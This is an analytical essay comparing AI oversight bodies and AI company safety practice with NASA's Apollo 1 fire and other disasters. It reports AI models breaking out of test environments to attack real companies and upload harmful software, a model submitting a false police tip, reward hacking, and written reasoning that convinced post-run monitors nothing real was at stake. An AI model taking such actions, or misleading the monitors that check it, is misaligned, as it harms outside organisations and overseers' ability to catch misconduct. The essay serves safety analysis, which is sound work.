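Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. The same kind of arrangement failed at NASA, where safety staff got most of their funding from the activities they were checking. Still, even Brundage and colleagues want auditing to grow quickly, because AI is advancing quickly, and a weak audit in December could become a better one later. The greater risk is that the companies and the White House treat hiring an auditor as success in itself.

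### Who can stop the work

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | CAISSI | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ChatGPT and rapid progress in AI | The same | Rivalry with China | Accord with six companies | AI's growing skill at hacking |
| Time from trigger to opening | 5 months to the taskforce, 11 to the institute | 11 months to the announcement, 14 to a director | No single event | 5 days to the announcement, 16 to the first meeting | No single event; 60 days allowed after the order |
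| Legal basis | No law of its own; part of a ministry | No law of its own; part of NIST | Executive order | President's announcement and a charter | Executive order |
| Handles dangerous systems itself? | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests | Yes, in national laboratories | No | Yes, in classified tests |
| Who can stop its work | Ministers | Commerce Secretary or president | Energy Secretary or president | President | President |
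| Who inspects it | Parliament and the National Audit Office | Congress and the department's inspector general | Congress, the department's inspector general and, at defence nuclear sites, an advisory board | Nobody named at its launch | Congress, largely in secret |

None of the five bodies has an independent safety authority. The people who can stop the work also want its results, and the auditors and legislators who inspect it look mainly at money and management. A parliamentary committee is unlikely to notice a flaw in a test environment. Companies can also block an assessment by declining to hand over a model.

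The power to stop a company is even rarer. Britain's institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous and publish its findings, but it can't block a release. In the United States, the Commerce Department can do so through export controls, and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can do so after a company has broken the law. For now the assessors resemble NASA's safety office, which could only advise before the Apollo 1 fire.

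### What speed gained and what it cost

The best argument for founding these bodies quickly is that a careful founding would have taken years. If Britain had begun an inquiry into AI on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had taken as long as it did to set up the Health and Safety Executive, the new inspectorate would open in mid-2027. Instead, Britain had a testing team within a year and had examined models before their release within two years. It also recruited researchers when few governments were competing for them. The American institute took nine months after its announcement to sign an agreement with any company, which suggests that Britain's early start helped. But Britain also had more money for testing and a prime minister who took a personal interest, so speed alone may not explain its lead.

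Britain's lack of a statute was even an advantage at first. A law passed in April 2023 would probably have fixed the taskforce's original purpose of building and adopting AI, but without one, Hogarth could turn it into a safety tester in months. Statutes can preserve mistakes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, worked under a weak statutory design for nearly 40 years.

The same freedom let later ministers change the body's purpose again. The British team has had four names in under two years and the American one has had three in three years, though both kept testing models. Within five months of taking office, the Trump administration had given the American centre the job of defending the industry, and it did not need a vote in Congress to do so. A minister who found test results inconvenient could use the same power to end the tests.

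This is also weak evidence for imprinting. Britain's body lost its competitive purpose within months, while the American centre started with a safety purpose and acquired a competitive one. The politicians overseeing them seem to have influenced them more than the circumstances of their founding did, although three years is too short to judge whether habits last.

### What slower designs would add

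Most proposals for a more deliberate structure would put someone between the companies and the politicians. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that Clayton will let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton oversaw such a body for stockbrokers when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust the six companies if they both define safety and judge their own compliance. He would admit hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members, and let them appeal to a government overseer when the companies reject their advice.

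The history of the nuclear operators' institute supports the idea of an overseer. Its peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. An AI version of the institute would need a regulator with the same power, and the United States doesn't have one. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to supervise company auditors, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

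Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would seek while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A company or country that hides incidents can now gain an advantage over an open one, and common disclosure rules would address this in a way that no national body can.

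A G20 agreement has no legal force, however, so the independent checks would depend on national laws. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). That sequence could leave the AI Security Institute without a statute for years. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded by treaty, took three and a half years to set up.

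The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses people, along with systems showing listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Critics object to its reach, including Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

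A department founded by statute would have legal duties and powers that a president couldn't cancel alone, but it would not be independent, because the president chooses its head and can dismiss them. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, should be harder to redirect. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended, so even a statute written after years of argument protects a regulator less than Congress intended.

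## Do AI companies in a race repeat the pattern?

Private companies build the most capable AI models, and some of them were founded in response to a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if somebody was bound to develop advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In April 2023 Musk said he would create a third option alongside OpenAI and Google, and that July he announced xAI, now part of SpaceX.

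The other leading companies have different histories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that he wanted to set a safety example that competitors would feel pressure to follow. Anthropic was also a reaction to a rival, but its founders said they objected to priorities, not to falling behind. DeepMind, now part of Google, started in London in 2010, when few people thought such AI was near. Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013 and reorganised its AI work in 2025 after its models had fallen behind.

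If being founded during a race makes a company careless for good, OpenAI and xAI should have worse safety records than Google. If present competition matters more, all three should make similar mistakes.

### The case that the companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies are prone to drift towards failure even when their staff are careful and well-meaning. They take four mechanisms from research on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and think these are now at work in AI.

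Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. When a test might delay a release, the person who wants the delay has to justify it, as the Thiokol engineers did. Past success then gives false assurance. If a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release, the company concludes that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to ask for stricter tests next time. Safety researchers, product teams and executives also work in separate groups, so a worrying finding may never reach the people who decide on a release. Outside oversight is weak. The companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies, and the expertise needed to judge a model develops mainly among the people who build them.

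According to Barkett and colleagues, one mechanism usually stood out in the older disasters, but all four operate together in AI. NASA at least drifted within mature procedures, and Boeing had 50 years of experience with the 737.

Their evidence about AI is mostly indirect, such as safety researchers who resigned in public, policies that companies rewrote, and benchmarks that missed bad behaviour. They concede that this evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest comparing the timing of every revision of a company's safety policy with outside events. A company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen them after a competitor's release. Nobody has yet done this systematically.

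A company that took the argument seriously might try to build a better safety culture. Kroll and colleagues, following Silbey, warn against treating culture as a component that engineers can install, like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organisation has agreed in advance to accept the short-term loss. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little, because the rest of the group treated the objections as a formality. They list a safety review without veto power among the warning signs at AI companies, and on their account even a large safety team proves little unless it can stop a release.

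### Tests that reached real systems

Outsiders got firmer evidence in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found similar cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

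In these tests a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block hacking to find out what the model can do. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access. But they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. In six of 141,006 runs, a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations.

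- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

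Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It withdrew that view on 9 September. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually carried on. They concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company said it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

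CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In this case the internet connection was intentional, because the institute normally left it on for such tests.

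This pattern counts against the idea that the way each company was founded explains the failures. OpenAI was set up to beat Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and DeepMind began without a rival, yet tests at all three failed in similar ways within months of one another. The British institute's case also weakens the idea that commercial pressure was the cause, since the institute has no product to sell. The simplest remaining explanation is that the hazard was new. Models had become good enough at hacking to do damage from inside a test, and the people who designed the tests hadn't yet adapted.

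### How far the likeness to Apollo 1 goes

The plugs-out test in January 1967 didn't count as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own mistake in its July report, writing that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". In both cases people focused on the hazard that was missing and overlooked one that was present, which was pure oxygen in the first and a skilled hacker in the second.

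| | Plugs-out test, 1967 | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it seemed safe | No fuel in the rocket | Only fictional targets |
| What people overlooked | Oxygen above normal air pressure | A capable model with an open connection |
| The precaution they relied on | Removing sources of ignition | Sealing the test environment |
| Whom it harmed | The crew | Outside organisations |
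| Time until anyone knew | Seconds | Up to about seven months |

Earlier success misled people in both cases. In Anthropic's July count, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. At that rate, 96% of 1,000-run batches would contain no break-ins, so a clean batch was almost no evidence that the environment was sealed.

There had also been warnings, because Anthropic had reported milder examples of the same reckless behaviour when it released earlier models. A proper check turned out to be easy, as it had for NASA after the fire, and Anthropic found its first three incidents the day after it began looking. The evidence was already in its own files, but staff had generally reviewed only a sample of them. This differs from the night before Challenger's launch, because it seems nobody at Anthropic had read the records that would have shown the problem.

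The differences are just as important. The damage in 2026 was to data and computer systems, and nobody died. The Apollo crew knew they were taking part in a test, but the organisations that Claude attacked did not know one was under way. In that respect they were more like the people living downwind of Hanford.

Oxygen also behaves the same way every time, so when NASA burned its mock-up of the cabin, engineers learned what had happened in the real one. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their results don't show how they would behave on the real internet.

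Finally, unlike a fire, an AI model can produce reasoning that convinces a monitor not to raise the alarm. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the incidents.

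### Hazards missing from the list

In two other cases at Anthropic, as with the oxygen in the Apollo cabin, the people who listed the hazards left one out.

On 18 July 2026 a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it didn't mislead any detectives.

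The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The full gap was longer, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases in which models had got round restrictions on real websites, including some government sites. The company judged the practical effect minimal but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

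The second case concerns the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused harm, but it has raised its estimate of the risk as of February from very low to low. It also said the discovery makes it more likely that similar unknown gaps exist.

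### What Anthropic changed

Some of Anthropic's safety changes resemble NASA's. NASA reclassified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, and Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by Anthropic on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. Before restarting them, it added software that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test, ends the run and alerts a person.

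Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor each run as it happens. They should also check that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Instructions should now tell the model not to use the internet. The old wording told it that there was no internet, which became false in the spring when somebody left a connection open. The new wording would still apply if that happened again.

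The British institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August.

### Evidence of restraint

If the drift argument is right, companies under pressure will hide problems and keep going, but some of what happened in 2026 doesn't fit. Almost everything outsiders know about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic, which corrected its account within six weeks, and the correction made its models look worse. By contrast, the British public waited 30 years for the original report on the Windscale fire. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can see the test records and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. However, no law would have forced Anthropic to grant this access.

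Anthropic had also slowed down before the incidents became known. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and most work on new features stopped.

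The same account contains the best evidence of production pressure. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay on an online forum, adds an example from the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which staff under time pressure used the model to repair the software that was evaluating it. The company sometimes gave way to the pressure and sometimes resisted it.

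The largest step came in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas NASA stopped flying astronauts only after three of them had died.

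The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because the 42-day pause covers one activity while smaller-scale research continues. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but even if it were five times too low, the postponement would be about two weeks. The six weeks may still be worth having if staff use them to find faults like those in the test environments.

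One company can't do much more on its own without losing ground, as the racing model would predict. For this reason, in the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed.

The forum essay presents Apollo as the model for such restraint. It argues that the 20-month break after the fire helped NASA reach the Moon, which is reasonable, and Slayton thought the same. Its claim that NASA never skipped a step or changed a milestone to suit the schedule is too flattering. When the lunar lander was running late in 1968, NASA rearranged its flights and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one.

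### Objections to the comparison

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters, and any study of disasters will find warnings that people ignored. They accept this and say their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review adds only a little support, because the researchers in those studies were usually looking for drift.

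AI companies could answer the objection better than NASA could, because they keep records of what their models do in tests. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. This gives a count of near misses as well as disasters, which accident inquiries almost never have. The count is less reliable because Anthropic searched its own records, used Claude to review them, and had already missed a case.

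A second objection is that companies are not agencies, but the older cases included Thiokol, Boeing and an electricity company, so commercial firms can clearly drift. Some differences make drift more likely in AI companies, and others make it less likely. An AI company can lose its customers and investors if it slows down, and its race has no end date, as NASA's did in 1969, after which the pressure should ease. But its staff can resign and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, or speak out together.

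Companies are also less accountable to the public than agencies are. NASA published its full report on the Apollo fire, but members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that Anthropic had not given them the information they requested about its incidents. They also noted that Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, the break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

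The third objection is that software, unlike a rocket, can be withdrawn. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with two models in June when the Commerce Department insisted. But no one can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Withdrawal also would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened in tests, some of them before the model's release. Mythos 5's harmful software was online for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. Regulators can also choose to delay a withdrawal, as they did after the first 737 MAX crash.

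The last and strongest objection is that a profession must have a standard before it can drift from one. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why nobody can set such a figure for AI: there are no long-run accident rates, the ways a model can fail are poorly defined, and the models keep changing. Independent checking is also rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI safety, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim, although nine discussed remaining risks. The sample is tiny, and a single researcher classified the papers.

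The objection limits what drift can explain. Drift fits the O-rings, which had a written standard, better than it fits AI models, for which Barkett and colleagues say common practice has become the standard. But Anthropic did have a rule that its test environment should have no internet access, and for months nobody checked whether the environment met this rule. An AI company can seal a dangerous experiment, test the seal and watch the experiment while it runs without a theory of how a model might fail. Nuclear and chemical engineers have done all three for decades.
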